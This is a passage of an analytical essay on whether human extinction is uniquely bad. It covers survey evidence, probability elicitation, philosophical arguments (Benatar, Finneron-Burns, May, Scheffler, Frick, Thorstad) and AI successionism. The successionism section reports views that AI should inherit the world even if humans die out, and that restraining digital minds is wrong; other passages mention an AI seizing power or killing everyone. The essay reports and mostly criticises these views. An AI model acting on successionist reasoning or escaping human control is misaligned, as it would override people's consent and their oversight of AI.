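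The sterility version gives mixed support to the idea that sympathy for the victims keeps people from thinking about the future. It raised the share a lot in Britain, but the rise in the United States was small enough to be due to chance. Even with nobody killed, most people in both countries still thought the first step was greater. Perhaps they counted a different harm to individuals, the grief of people who could never have the children they wanted. The zebra result could also come from sympathy, since people may feel less for dead zebras than for dead humans. But it could instead come from people being used to thinking of wild animals as species, because conservation campaigns present them that way.

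To measure reflection, Schubert and colleagues gave participants a short test of puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In both countries, people who scored higher were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This may mean careful thought leads people towards Parfit's view, but people who are good at puzzles also differ from others in education and much else, and the experiment did not make anyone think for longer. The commenter from The Unjournal thought the excellent-future version showed at most that people are "not extremely resistant to this argument".

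People can also fail this test while caring a great deal about the future. With 8.2 billion people alive, the first step in the experiment kills 6.56 billion people, and the second kills the remaining 1.64 billion and ends humanity's future. The second step is worse only if losing that future is worse than 4.92 billion deaths. Someone who thought it as bad as 4 billion deaths would give the same answer as someone who thought it didn't matter at all.

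People seem to value the future more when they don't have to weigh it against billions of deaths. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a humanity of a million people at a time lasting 300,000 years to a shorter one with more people alive at once. Today's population would live the same total number of years in about 37 years. People who prefer the longer future with fewer people alive at once care about humanity's continuation as well as how much life there is.

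### How likely, and how likely it would have to be

Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible can still put other things first if they think it is unlikely. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people to estimate the chance of extinction, and then to say how high it would have to be before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. They ran five studies between 2022 and 2024 with 2,147 people, 143 of them in China and the rest in the United States.

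Between 66 and 70 per cent of the people in the first three studies said human extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. Between 7 and 9 per cent said it would be good, a view some philosophers have defended, and the rest said it would be neither. The 78 per cent in the 2019 study may be higher partly because that question offered no middle answer. When Coleman and colleagues showed people a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, the most popular were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The first is close to Parfit's reason, although people who chose it from a list might not have thought of it themselves.

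The median estimate of the probability of human extinction this century was 5 per cent among Americans and 15 per cent among Chinese respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. About three-quarters of each group put the probability at 1 per cent or more. But the median probability at which respondents thought prevention should become the very highest priority was 30 per cent for the Americans and 40 per cent for the Chinese. Seventy-one per cent of the Americans and 64 per cent of the Chinese set this threshold above their own estimate.

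Although the 71 per cent seem to have noticed the danger and judged it too unlikely to be the very highest priority, 63 per cent of the Americans surveyed agreed, when asked another question, that reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Since the two groups add up to 134 per cent, at least 34 per cent must have given both answers, which makes it hard to see a considered judgement in them.

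People rank extinction much lower when they have to compare it with other problems. In a later study, 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, with an average rank of 5.3. Health care came first at 2.6, followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked below extinction. Participants disagreed sharply about extinction. The ranks they gave it varied more than random ranks would have, so many participants must have put it near the top and many more near the bottom.

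Ninety-two per cent of the first American group said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. On a scale from 1 to 7, people in the ranking study rated governments' power to reduce it at 5.8, companies' at 4.9 and a typical citizen's at 3.0. These ratings fit the evidence that people leave such dangers to governments because they feel unable to help.

They may also think that governments are already dealing with it. The first American group believed that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing the risk of extinction, and thought it should spend 11 per cent (both figures are medians). Two per cent would be about $2 trillion a year, and 11 per cent would be more than $10 trillion, at least 25 times what Shulman and Thornley want the United States to spend over a decade. Few participants had probably worked out these sums, but people who think the world already spends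 2 per cent of its income on the problem have less reason to worry that it is neglected.

### How much the percentages mean

An earlier American survey, reported in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, found the same median. In July 2018, its 395 respondents put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent within 50 years, 5 per cent within 100 and 20 per cent within 500. The first two figures imply a chance of about 4 per cent in the second fifty years, four times as high as in the first. People therefore seem to place most of the danger in the next 100 years towards the end of their lives or after them. That is a reason to put other things first, though some may simply have given a bigger number because the period was longer.

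Participants in that survey were fairly sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 65 out of 100 in their 100-year estimates. But in a comment box at the end, 49 of them wrote that they rarely or never think about human extinction, and about 94 called the survey thought-provoking or something similar. These comments are some of the most direct evidence of low salience, because nobody had asked participants how often they thought about extinction. They also suggest that many participants made their confident estimates on the spot.

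Such estimates can change enormously with the form of the question. In 2017 the researcher Spencer Greenberg asked two groups of more than 200 people an identically worded question about the next 50 years. The median answer was 1 per cent in one group and 0.00001 per cent in the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces a 2022 tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated such risks. In a connected public survey, people gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than in percentages. One of the institute's staff wrote that the size of the effect had surprised them all.

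Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may type "1 per cent" because it feels like the bottom of the scale, or "1 in 10 million" because lotteries have odds like that. Neither number is a belief the person already held. The 5 per cent is therefore poor evidence that the public agrees with experts, whose median in the tournament was 6 per cent. The gap between 5 and 30 per cent is more informative, because people gave both figures on the same scale. It probably means they consider extinction possible but well short of an emergency.

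Some people may also have had a religious end of the world in mind. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* describes a questionnaire that asks separately how soon people expect the world to end, whether humans will cause it and whether a divine force will. A believer who expects God to end the world may give a high probability of extinction and see no point in a government programme to prevent it.

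### Is 30 per cent a reasonable threshold?

Expected-value reasoning multiplies how bad an outcome would be by its probability. A 29 per cent chance of extinction, just below the American threshold, would mean about 2.4 billion expected deaths, yet the median participant would still put something else first.

The 30 per cent threshold looks stranger when compared with the threshold for a smaller disaster. Suppose someone would make saving a city of a million people the top priority if it had a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed. Extinction threatens 8.2 billion people, 8,200 times as many, so if both dangers are equally easy to reduce, that person should make preventing extinction the top priority at a probability of about 0.006 per cent. A threshold of 30 per cent is nearly 5,000 times as high.

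But the right threshold also depends on how much the effort would achieve. Suppose a government can spend a sum of money either on a health programme that saves 1 million lives a year for 75 years, or 75 million in all, or on removing a fraction *f* of the risk of extinction. If the chance of extinction is *p*, the second option saves *p* × *f* × 8.2 billion expected lives. The two options save the same number of expected lives when *p* = 75 million / (*f* × 8.2 billion).

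| Share of the extinction risk that the money removes | Chance of extinction at which prevention becomes the better use |
|---|---|
| 3% | 30% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

On these invented but not absurd figures, a threshold of 30 per cent is right for someone who thinks the money would remove about 3 per cent of the danger. Participants could easily have believed that, since most said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, and 3 per cent is a slight reduction. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about this in detail, and that some people may think risk reduction possible in principle but doubt that anyone can find measures that work. If Bostrom's 10^16 future lives count as well, the threshold for a 3 per cent cut drops to about 1 in 4 million, and this kind of pessimism can no longer justify a threshold of 30 per cent.

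"The very highest priority" is also a strict standard. The Dutch government spends heavily on flood defences without ranking them above everything else, and the first billion spent on any problem usually does more good than the hundredth. A person could want much more spent on preventing extinction and still rank an emergency first. People may also believe that a government owes more to a patient who is ill now than to the possible victims of a possible disaster. Coleman and colleagues say their studies did not examine this closely.

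A high threshold can be a sensible defence against exaggeration too. Most people have no way to check whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent or 10, and they have heard many predictions of doom. If they put everything else aside whenever somebody claimed a 1 per cent chance of extinction, anyone with a frightening story could set their priorities. But a cautious person who cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average one should usually accept a lower threshold for extinction than expected-value reasoning suggests.

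### Reasons that moved the threshold but not the priority

Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In January 2023 they asked half of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. All 1,000 then answered the same question about the whole world. Thinking about the city first should make people see how much worse it would be to lose the whole world, and so name a lower probability for it.

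The other experiment, in March 2023, had 568 participants. Some first took a 10-to-15-minute course in expected-value reasoning. One example was a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but was worth the cost of preparing for because it could kill thousands of people. Eighty-five per cent got at least two of three practice problems right. Coleman and colleagues then told them to use the method in the remaining questions.

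Both experiments measured priority by asking people to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five current issues: health care, education, law and order, transport and homelessness. People answered on a scale from −3 (a strong preference for the current issue) to +3 (a strong preference for preventing extinction).

| | City question: without it | City question: with it | Course: without it | Course: with it |
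|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median threshold | 20% | 9.5% | 22% | 20% |
| Share whose threshold exceeded their own estimate | 75% | 63% | 61% | 77% |
| Average priority | 0.54 | 0.64 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The city question halved the threshold, but priority rose by only 0.10, which could be chance. The course changed neither the threshold nor priority, but it lowered people's median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 per cent to 5, so more of them thought extinction was not likely enough to come first. Perhaps the training in small probabilities led them to use smaller numbers. The question about the chance of extinction may also have raised the initial 12 per cent estimate by naming nuclear war, asteroids, AI and engineered pandemics as possible causes. In another study, where the question named no causes, the median was 5 per cent.

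Coleman and colleagues conclude that people don't mainly set their priorities by comparing the odds with a threshold, and that the priorities may be "relatively fixed". The course is fairly good evidence for the first claim, since people who had just learned the method and been told to use it gave the same priorities as people who hadn't. But the course might have made no difference because people didn't see how to apply the method to extinction, or because they already reasoned roughly that way.

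The city question is weaker evidence. It brought only about 12% of people to a threshold at or below their own estimate. If each of them had raised their priority by one point and nobody else had changed, the average would have risen by 0.12, which is about the rise observed. An experiment with 1,000 people can't distinguish so small a rise from chance.

The second claim, that priorities are fixed, fits poorly with the results from the two groups that received no intervention. In January the average was 0.54, so people slightly favoured preventing extinction over the five issues. In March it was −0.68, so they favoured the issues. Both groups came from the same recruitment website and used the same scale, yet their averages differed by 1.2 points, about twelve times the effect of the city question. The order of the questions may explain the difference. The January group had just read a scenario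 in which everyone in the world dies, and estimated the real odds only at the end, whereas the March group began with the odds. If so, priorities shift easily with whatever people happen to be thinking about.

In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, a few sentences about the long term doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. This is partly because those participants had to choose between two answers. Someone who values the lost future at 4.5 billion deaths and is persuaded to raise that to 5 billion will switch answers, but the same small change would hardly show on a seven-point scale. Judging an imagined outcome also requires no trade-off, whereas ranking extinction above health care means giving hospitals lower priority, and people have many reasons to care about hospitals that a paragraph about the far future doesn't address.

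The interventions also differed. The city question compared deaths with more deaths, which people were already thinking about, and the course taught multiplication. Neither mentioned the long future, though a reminder of it had changed people's answers in 2019. So the experiments do not show that people who come to see extinction as uniquely bad would keep the same priorities. A researcher could test this by giving people the 2019 reminder and then asking them to rank extinction against health care.

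In all the surveys, people's beliefs about the odds have little to do with their priorities. In the 2018 survey, the correlation between people's estimates of the risk and the priority they wanted the government to give it was about 0.18, so the estimates accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in priority. The Argument's poll of voters showed a similarly weak link. The link is weak partly because some estimates are so rough that they could hardly predict anything.

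### Concern for future generations

In *Moral Future-Thinking*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 1,652 people and found that they gave future generations lower moral standing than people alive today. In a review of the obstacles to helping future people, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) also report that people feel less responsibility for generations further in the future.

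*Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* reports 15 studies in which participants ranked future people below family and friends, and also below present-day groups that already receive little concern, including marginalised people and animals. They did this even when they could give everyone as much concern as they liked, so the ranking did not come only from having to divide limited concern and putting the living first. People who usually care a great deal about future generations showed the same pattern.

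Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) say that people give little weight to future generations because they are uncertain about the future and reluctant to put its needs ahead of present ones. Someone who is unsure what people in 2300 will need might care more if they knew more, but someone who thinks the living should come first has a moral view that better forecasts wouldn't change.

A minority does give future people a lot of weight. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) describe a questionnaire that measures agreement with longtermist principles. People who score high on it are more aware of extinction threats and more generous towards future people. They write that longtermist ideas have "a foothold in the general population", although few people give money or change careers because of them.

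Concern for future people can also grow with encouragement. *Cultivating Multigenerational Moral Expansion* describes three studies with 8,775 people, one of which covered five countries. Some participants played the leader of a committee that protects future generations, and others worked through a philosophical exercise about reducing harm to them. Both activities raised participants' expressed concern for future generations. When participants had only a fixed amount of concern to distribute, they took the extra from their own groups. This shows more than general goodwill, but the trade-off was hypothetical, and participants who had just played the leader could tell which answer fit the role.

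People may also misjudge how much others care. Good Good Good's *New study*, in which researchers describe their own work, reports that Americans care more about future generations than is commonly thought. This is consistent with the low ranking, because people can care about their descendants and still care more about everyone else. People similarly underestimate how many others would pay to fight climate change. A politician who makes the same mistake about future generations will underestimate how many votes there are in protecting them.

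## Reasoned grounds for giving humanity's survival no special weight

Someone who puts future generations last may have a good argument. The South African philosopher David Benatar goes much further in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argues that every birth harms the child, so it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out.

### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar compares a person existing with the same person never existing. For someone who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. If that person had never existed, there would be no pain, which Benatar calls good even though nobody would be there to enjoy it. There would be no pleasure either, but he does not call this bad, because nobody would be deprived of it.

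| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar thinks never existing is better than existing as far as pain goes, and no worse as far as pleasure goes, because a lack of pleasure is a drawback only for someone who is deprived of it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage.

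He defends the asymmetry by pointing to things most people already believe. They think a couple have a duty not to conceive a child they know would live in agony, but no duty to conceive one who would be happy. People also feel sorry for those who suffer in distant countries, but do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on Mars.

The beliefs Benatar uses to support his asymmetry between pain and pleasure have other explanations. Raising a child takes twenty years of work, so a couple may be free not to have one even if the child's happiness would count for something. A critic can also ask why the absence of pain is good even when nobody enjoys it, if the absence of pleasure is not bad when nobody regrets it. Treating the two alike removes the asymmetry. Keeping it implies that a long and delightful life with a single pinprick would have been better not started, which Benatar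 accepts but few others can. He also argues separately that most lives are much worse than the people living them think, but that claim depends on evidence about human happiness and could turn out to be false.

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, points out that antinatalism, Benatar's position, is a strong one because it ranks extinction above survival even if all future people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. A follower of Benatar in the experiment by Schubert and colleagues would therefore not change their answer after reading that survivors would live without war, crime or depression.

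But Benatar does not want anyone killed, because he thinks death harms the person who dies. He would have humanity shrink by people not having children. Someone who shares his view could therefore oppose both having children and nuclear weapons.

### Nobody to miss out

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist. Anyone who holds this view can think life is wonderful and still see no loss in there being no people after extinction. If humanity dies out before 2200, the people who would have been born that year will never exist, so they lose nothing.

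Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepts only the last two, because people who are never born cannot object and a civilisation is not a person who could.

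On her account, it would be terribly wrong for an AI to kill everyone, but neither of her two reasons would apply if everyone freely stopped having children and nobody minded.

Parfit raised the best-known difficulty for person-affecting views, the non-identity problem. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste in cheap containers that will leak in 200 years. The policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after two centuries no one alive would have existed without it. The leak shortens their lives, but their lives are still worth living. No one is worse off than they would otherwise have been, so on a strict person-affecting view nothing bad has happened. Most people find that hard to believe. If an outcome can be bad without being worse for anyone in particular, extinction might be bad in the same way.

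Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, try to show that even a theory based on individuals' claims can count the unborn. They borrow Parfit's idea that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for them than not existing. A woman who loves her life has received something good, although she was never in a worse condition before. If so, possible people might have a claim to exist. Beard and Kaczmarek add that this claim need not be equivalent to an existing person's claim to a benefit, so their view does not oblige anyone to have as many children as possible.

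I don't expect this to persuade Finneron-Burns, because if humanity dies out, no one will ever have the claim. The two sides disagree about whether a claim can exist without someone who has it, and facts about extinction can't settle that disagreement.

The philosopher James Lenman argues in *On becoming extinct* (2002) that, from an impersonal point of view, it makes no difference when humanity ends. It will end at some point, and IAI's *Is extinction bad* cites an estimate that 99.9 per cent of all plant and animal species that have ever existed are already gone. People do have personal reasons to want successors who will remember them and carry on their work, much as they would like to have children, and Lenman thinks this wish can be part of a good life.

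The obvious objection to Lenman is that a later end means a longer history. An audience loses no music if a concert is moved from Tuesday to Friday, but it does if the concert stops after ten minutes. Lenman can answer that a symphony would not improve if the orchestra played it for a week. The remaining question is whether humanity has already done most of what makes it worth having, and people who agree about everything else could disagree about that.

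### Humanity as a danger to animals

The American philosopher Todd May (2018) argues in his *New York Times* essay *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* that human extinction would be a tragedy but might also be a good thing. Humans cause animals immense suffering through factory farming, climate change and the spread of settlement, and he expects this to continue. He accepts that humans also bring art, science and a capacity for wonder that other animals lack, and that losing these would be a real loss. But he would not sacrifice one innocent person to save the works of Shakespeare, and he thinks few rescuers at a bombed Louvre would save the paintings before the visitors. If animal suffering matters anything like as much as human suffering, he concludes, there is far too much of it for art and science to justify.

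May calls this view only a "live possibility", and it disturbs him. He applies it only to future people, because asking people now alive to die would cause great suffering.

The Shakespeare test leaves out human happiness, which is most of what people would put on the other side of the scales. May, in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, a summary of his later book, adds it, and says that most people's lives contain more happiness than unhappiness. He also gives figures. Americans kill about 8 billion chickens, 130 million pigs and 32 million cows a year, so over 65 years of eating meat each person accounts for about 1,560 chickens and 22 pigs. (He also says 65 cows, but his national total works out at about 6.)

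A chicken raised for meat lives for about six weeks, so 1,560 of them live for about 180 years between them. If all of that time is miserable, it outweighs 75 good human years only if a bad year for a chicken is at least 40 per cent as bad as a good year for a person is good. Someone who puts the figure at 5 per cent can agree with May about factory farms and still think that humanity does more good than harm. This is only a rough test, because May's argument also covers other animals, including those that lose their habitat, but the result depends heavily on how a chicken's suffering compares with a person's wellbeing, and nobody knows how to make that comparison.

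Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) asks why people should not simply stop destroying the world rather than die out. In his later book May partly agrees. He wants less factory farming and deforestation, thinks both are possible, and uses the question of extinction to make these reforms feel urgent. His view therefore depends on a forecast of whether people will reform. If they gave up factory farming in 2080, most of his case would disappear, but an extinction in 2070 would deny them the chance. Wild animals would also go on eating one another alive, as May acknowledges, and nobody would be left who could help them. An AI that killed everyone to make room for its own projects would have little reason to spare other animals.

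The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, associated with the American activist Les Knight, asks people to stop having children for the sake of other species. According to Eulogies for Everyone's *The World* (2026), the movement bases its case on ecology and denies hating people. Persuasion is unlikely to bring about extinction. Even if 99 per cent of humanity joined, the remaining 82 million people could grow by 1 per cent a year and reach 8.2 billion again in about 460 years. The movement's supporters have clearly thought about human extinction, but they want everyone to choose it freely, which a catastrophe would not allow.

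### Making way for machines

Some people in the AI industry would accept the end of humanity if something better took over. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres quotes a Vox definition of AI successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct as a result.

The Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that AI, or people whose abilities AI has enhanced, will inevitably succeed humanity. He argued that no government or organisation can make humanity follow a single plan, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will go beyond human-level intelligence, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

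Even if every step of the argument is right, it doesn't show whether succession would be good, and Sutton agrees that succession could go well or badly. He welcomes it for other reasons. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he thinks building one would be a triumph. Animals and plants can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas AI could understand and redesign itself, and he counts this among the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life. He also thinks that humanity's record is poor, so he is open to change. He says people can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring or as strangers.

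Patel accepted the four steps but did not find them reassuring. He said that if people knew the next human generation would be Nazis, they would worry about handing over power, even to their own descendants. Parents try to teach their children honesty without planning their careers, and he wanted the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, then proposed that change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because an AI that seized power would be imposing change without people's consent, and most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control.

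Sutton has made the case elsewhere too. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, and BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a similar speech in Edmonton. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay that says Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued that restraining digital minds would be wrong. In an interview with Faggella, *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the British astronomer Martin Rees makes stepping aside conditional on AIs being conscious.

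Elon Musk's position is less clear. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Musk did not say in the post that people should die out. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace people with machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the post as a new version of an old warning from a man who still has concerns about AI safety.

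Other people in the industry sound resigned. In Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*, an employee of a large AI company says that rule by a benevolent AI is not his preferred outcome, but that he sees no alternative and fears that everyone might die. He resembles the people in earlier interviews who thought nothing could be done about nuclear weapons, and he has not decided that humanity's survival is unimportant.

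A successionist who wants a flourishing machine civilisation still has reason to fear an AI catastrophe. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* points out that humans have been able to destroy humanity for decades, so an AI's ability to do it wouldn't show that the AI was fit to carry on afterwards. An AI might kill everyone and then break down, ending progress for good. It might also run for a billion years and feel nothing, which would not meet Rees's condition. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, so even a committed successionist should want to wait until there is one.

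*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay from October 2025, suggests that successionism appeals to people who build AI because it relieves the tension between their work and its dangers. If so, some of them hold the view through motivated reasoning, though the view could still be true. The explanation also doesn't fit everyone, since May, who has no AI company, also thinks the world might be better off without people.

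Successionists could even claim to agree with Bostrom, because his definition of existential risk concerns the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that whether and how people ought to prevent extinction often depends on what they mean by humanity, which depends on what they value about it. Someone who values reason and science might see machines as a continuation of humanity, while someone who values families or dancing probably would not.

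Torres warns that successionism is only one way to replace humanity. Many technologists hope people will become digital beings, and Torres thinks these beings would soon find ordinary humans useless and let them die out. They might, but people preserve many things they have no use for, such as old churches and aging pets, so digital beings might preserve ordinary humans too.

### What extinction would take away

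Parfit and Bostrom reply to most of these positions by pointing to the future that extinction would prevent. Bostrom mainly counts the lost lives, while Parfit also counts what those people would achieve. The reply works only for someone who already thinks that a life that is never lived can be a loss. Benatar and Finneron-Burns deny this, so a larger estimate of the number of future lives will not persuade them.

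The philosopher Samuel Scheffler tries to avoid this problem in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means the life of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine living out their natural lives, with the Earth due to be destroyed thirty days after they die. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile and the last generation grows old. Nobody dies early, yet Scheffler expects people would lose heart. A cancer researcher would see little point in work that may take fifty years, and even writing a novel might seem empty. He concludes that much of what people value now depends on others living after them, in some ways more than on their own survival.

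Scheffler's argument requires that future people exist, but the reasons it gives concern people alive now. Someone with a person-affecting view can therefore accept it. Finneron-Burns's fourth reason, psychological trauma, already allows for it.

It is also a prediction about feelings, and Scheffler did not test it. Trisel (2004), in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, had already called the claim that life would be pointless without future generations "greatly exaggerated". A nurse who eases a patient's pain has done something worthwhile even if the world ends next week. It is also unclear how long people need humanity to last. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, which Scheffler discusses, a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because nobody else reasons like that. If a few more centuries are enough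 to keep people motivated, Scheffler's argument gives them a strong reason to prevent extinction in this century but little reason to care about Bostrom's 10^16 lives.

The philosopher Johann Frick defends humanity's survival without counting the unborn. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake because it can reason, respond to moral considerations, and create and appreciate art and science, and that the right way to treat something with this kind of value is to preserve it. People can want to keep a dying language alive without thinking that every additional speaker makes the world better, and Frick thinks they can likewise want humanity to continue without wanting as many humans as possible. As Beard and Kaczmarek note, he agrees with Finneron-Burns that the unborn have no claim to exist.

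Frick's reply therefore depends on what humanity already is and has shown it can do, and would hold even if the future were no better than the present. It also fits the preference Coleman and colleagues found for a smaller but longer-lasting humanity.

*The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* objects that nobody has an interest in the species as such. People care about their children, and about the countries and other institutions that they hope will protect them. Frick could answer that a thing can be worth preserving without being in anyone's interest, but this would not show how much humanity's value weighs against other things. May agrees that art and science are worth having for their own sake, but thinks animal suffering might outweigh them.

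*Unfinished Business* takes up a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that extinction would leave important business undone. This reply depends most directly on the past, because someone has to begin a project before extinction can interrupt it. The masons who started Cologne Cathedral in 1248 never saw it finished, and their work would have achieved less if their successors had not completed it in 1880. The argument applies less to a humanity that had finished its main projects, or that had never begun any worth finishing.

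The loss of human progress, a popular reason among the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed, could mean the loss of progress already made or of progress still to come. People who mean the first might be satisfied with a small, stable population that preserves existing knowledge, while people who mean the second may want much more.

### When high risk makes safety less valuable

A person can value future lives as much as Bostrom does and still deny that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that it becomes harder to defend the overwhelming importance of preventing extinction the more dangerous the world is.

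Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the chance of extinction in each century, and suppose that both stay constant forever. Humanity enjoys the first century only if it survives that century's risk, so the century's expected value is (1 − *r*)*v*. The second century's is (1 − *r*)²*v*, because humanity must survive both. Adding up all the centuries gives *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, so the whole future is worth only 4 centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent, but 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

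Now suppose that a safety programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and does nothing about later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth *v*, and the expected value of the later ones, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*. The programme's value is therefore:

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

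A more dangerous world has more risk to remove, but its future is shorter by the same factor, so removing a given share of the risk is worth the same however high the risk is. Even a programme that removed all of this century's risk would be worth just one century of human life.

| Risk of extinction per century | Value of surviving this century | Gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 percentage points |
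|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.005*v* |
| 2% | 50*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.05*v* |
| 0.2% | 500*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* |

Reducing the risk by a fixed amount is worth less in a more dangerous world, as in Growiec and Prettner's paradox. Here, it is worth a hundred times less when the risk is 20 per cent than when it is 0.2 per cent.

Thorstad considers several changes that might make reducing risk more valuable. If the value of each century grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth is worth 100 times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk from 20 per cent to 18 per cent is still worth only half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, which is far more than any known policy could do, would be worth five-ninths of the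 present century under the original assumptions.

The most promising reply is that the danger may not last. The American astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent powerful technology, and that those which survive it become much safer. If so, surviving this century could lead to a very long future. The table gives Thorstad's figures for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20 per cent per century during the perilous period.

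| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* |

The case for giving humanity's survival special weight requires the danger to be short and followed by great safety. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and has a 64 per cent chance of surviving, so she should spend heavily on protection. The other faces it for a year and is almost certain to die whatever he does, so he should make the most of the time he has.

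Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but does not explain how this would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that governments may keep spending too little.

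The weakest point in his case is that he sets aside the possibility of AI ending the time of perils, for instance through one system put in charge of managing every other risk. For many people who worry about AI, this possibility is the main reason to expect either extinction or lasting safety within a lifetime or two.

A person can also value the cut in risk highly without being sure that the danger will pass. Suppose somebody gives only a 10 per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table, with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01 per cent. That chance alone makes the one-tenth cut worth 16 centuries (0.1 × 160*v*), which is 160 times its value under constant risk. To keep the value low, Thorstad has to argue that such a future is very improbable, not just doubtful, or that people should not let a small chance of an enormous gain decide what they do.

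His result also does not affect the modest standard, which counts only people now alive and so does not depend on how long humanity lasts. Thorstad says that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today. He has shown that someone can share Bostrom's moral views and still reject his conclusion, but he has not given a reason to spend nothing on reducing existential risk.

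### How many people hold these views

People can give the same survey answer for different reasons. The 7 to 9 per cent of Americans who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good might include followers of Benatar, people who think about animals as May does, and people reacting to the news. Person-affecting views may have much wider support. The people Schubert and colleagues surveyed were close to neutral on whether an additional happy person makes the world better, which is roughly the answer such views imply. But someone who had never considered the question might also choose the middle of the scale.

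The evidence on AI succession comes from journalists. The *Wall Street Journal* essay calls it "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco saw handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, but she had lived there for only three weeks. Accepting control by an AI is also very different from accepting extinction.

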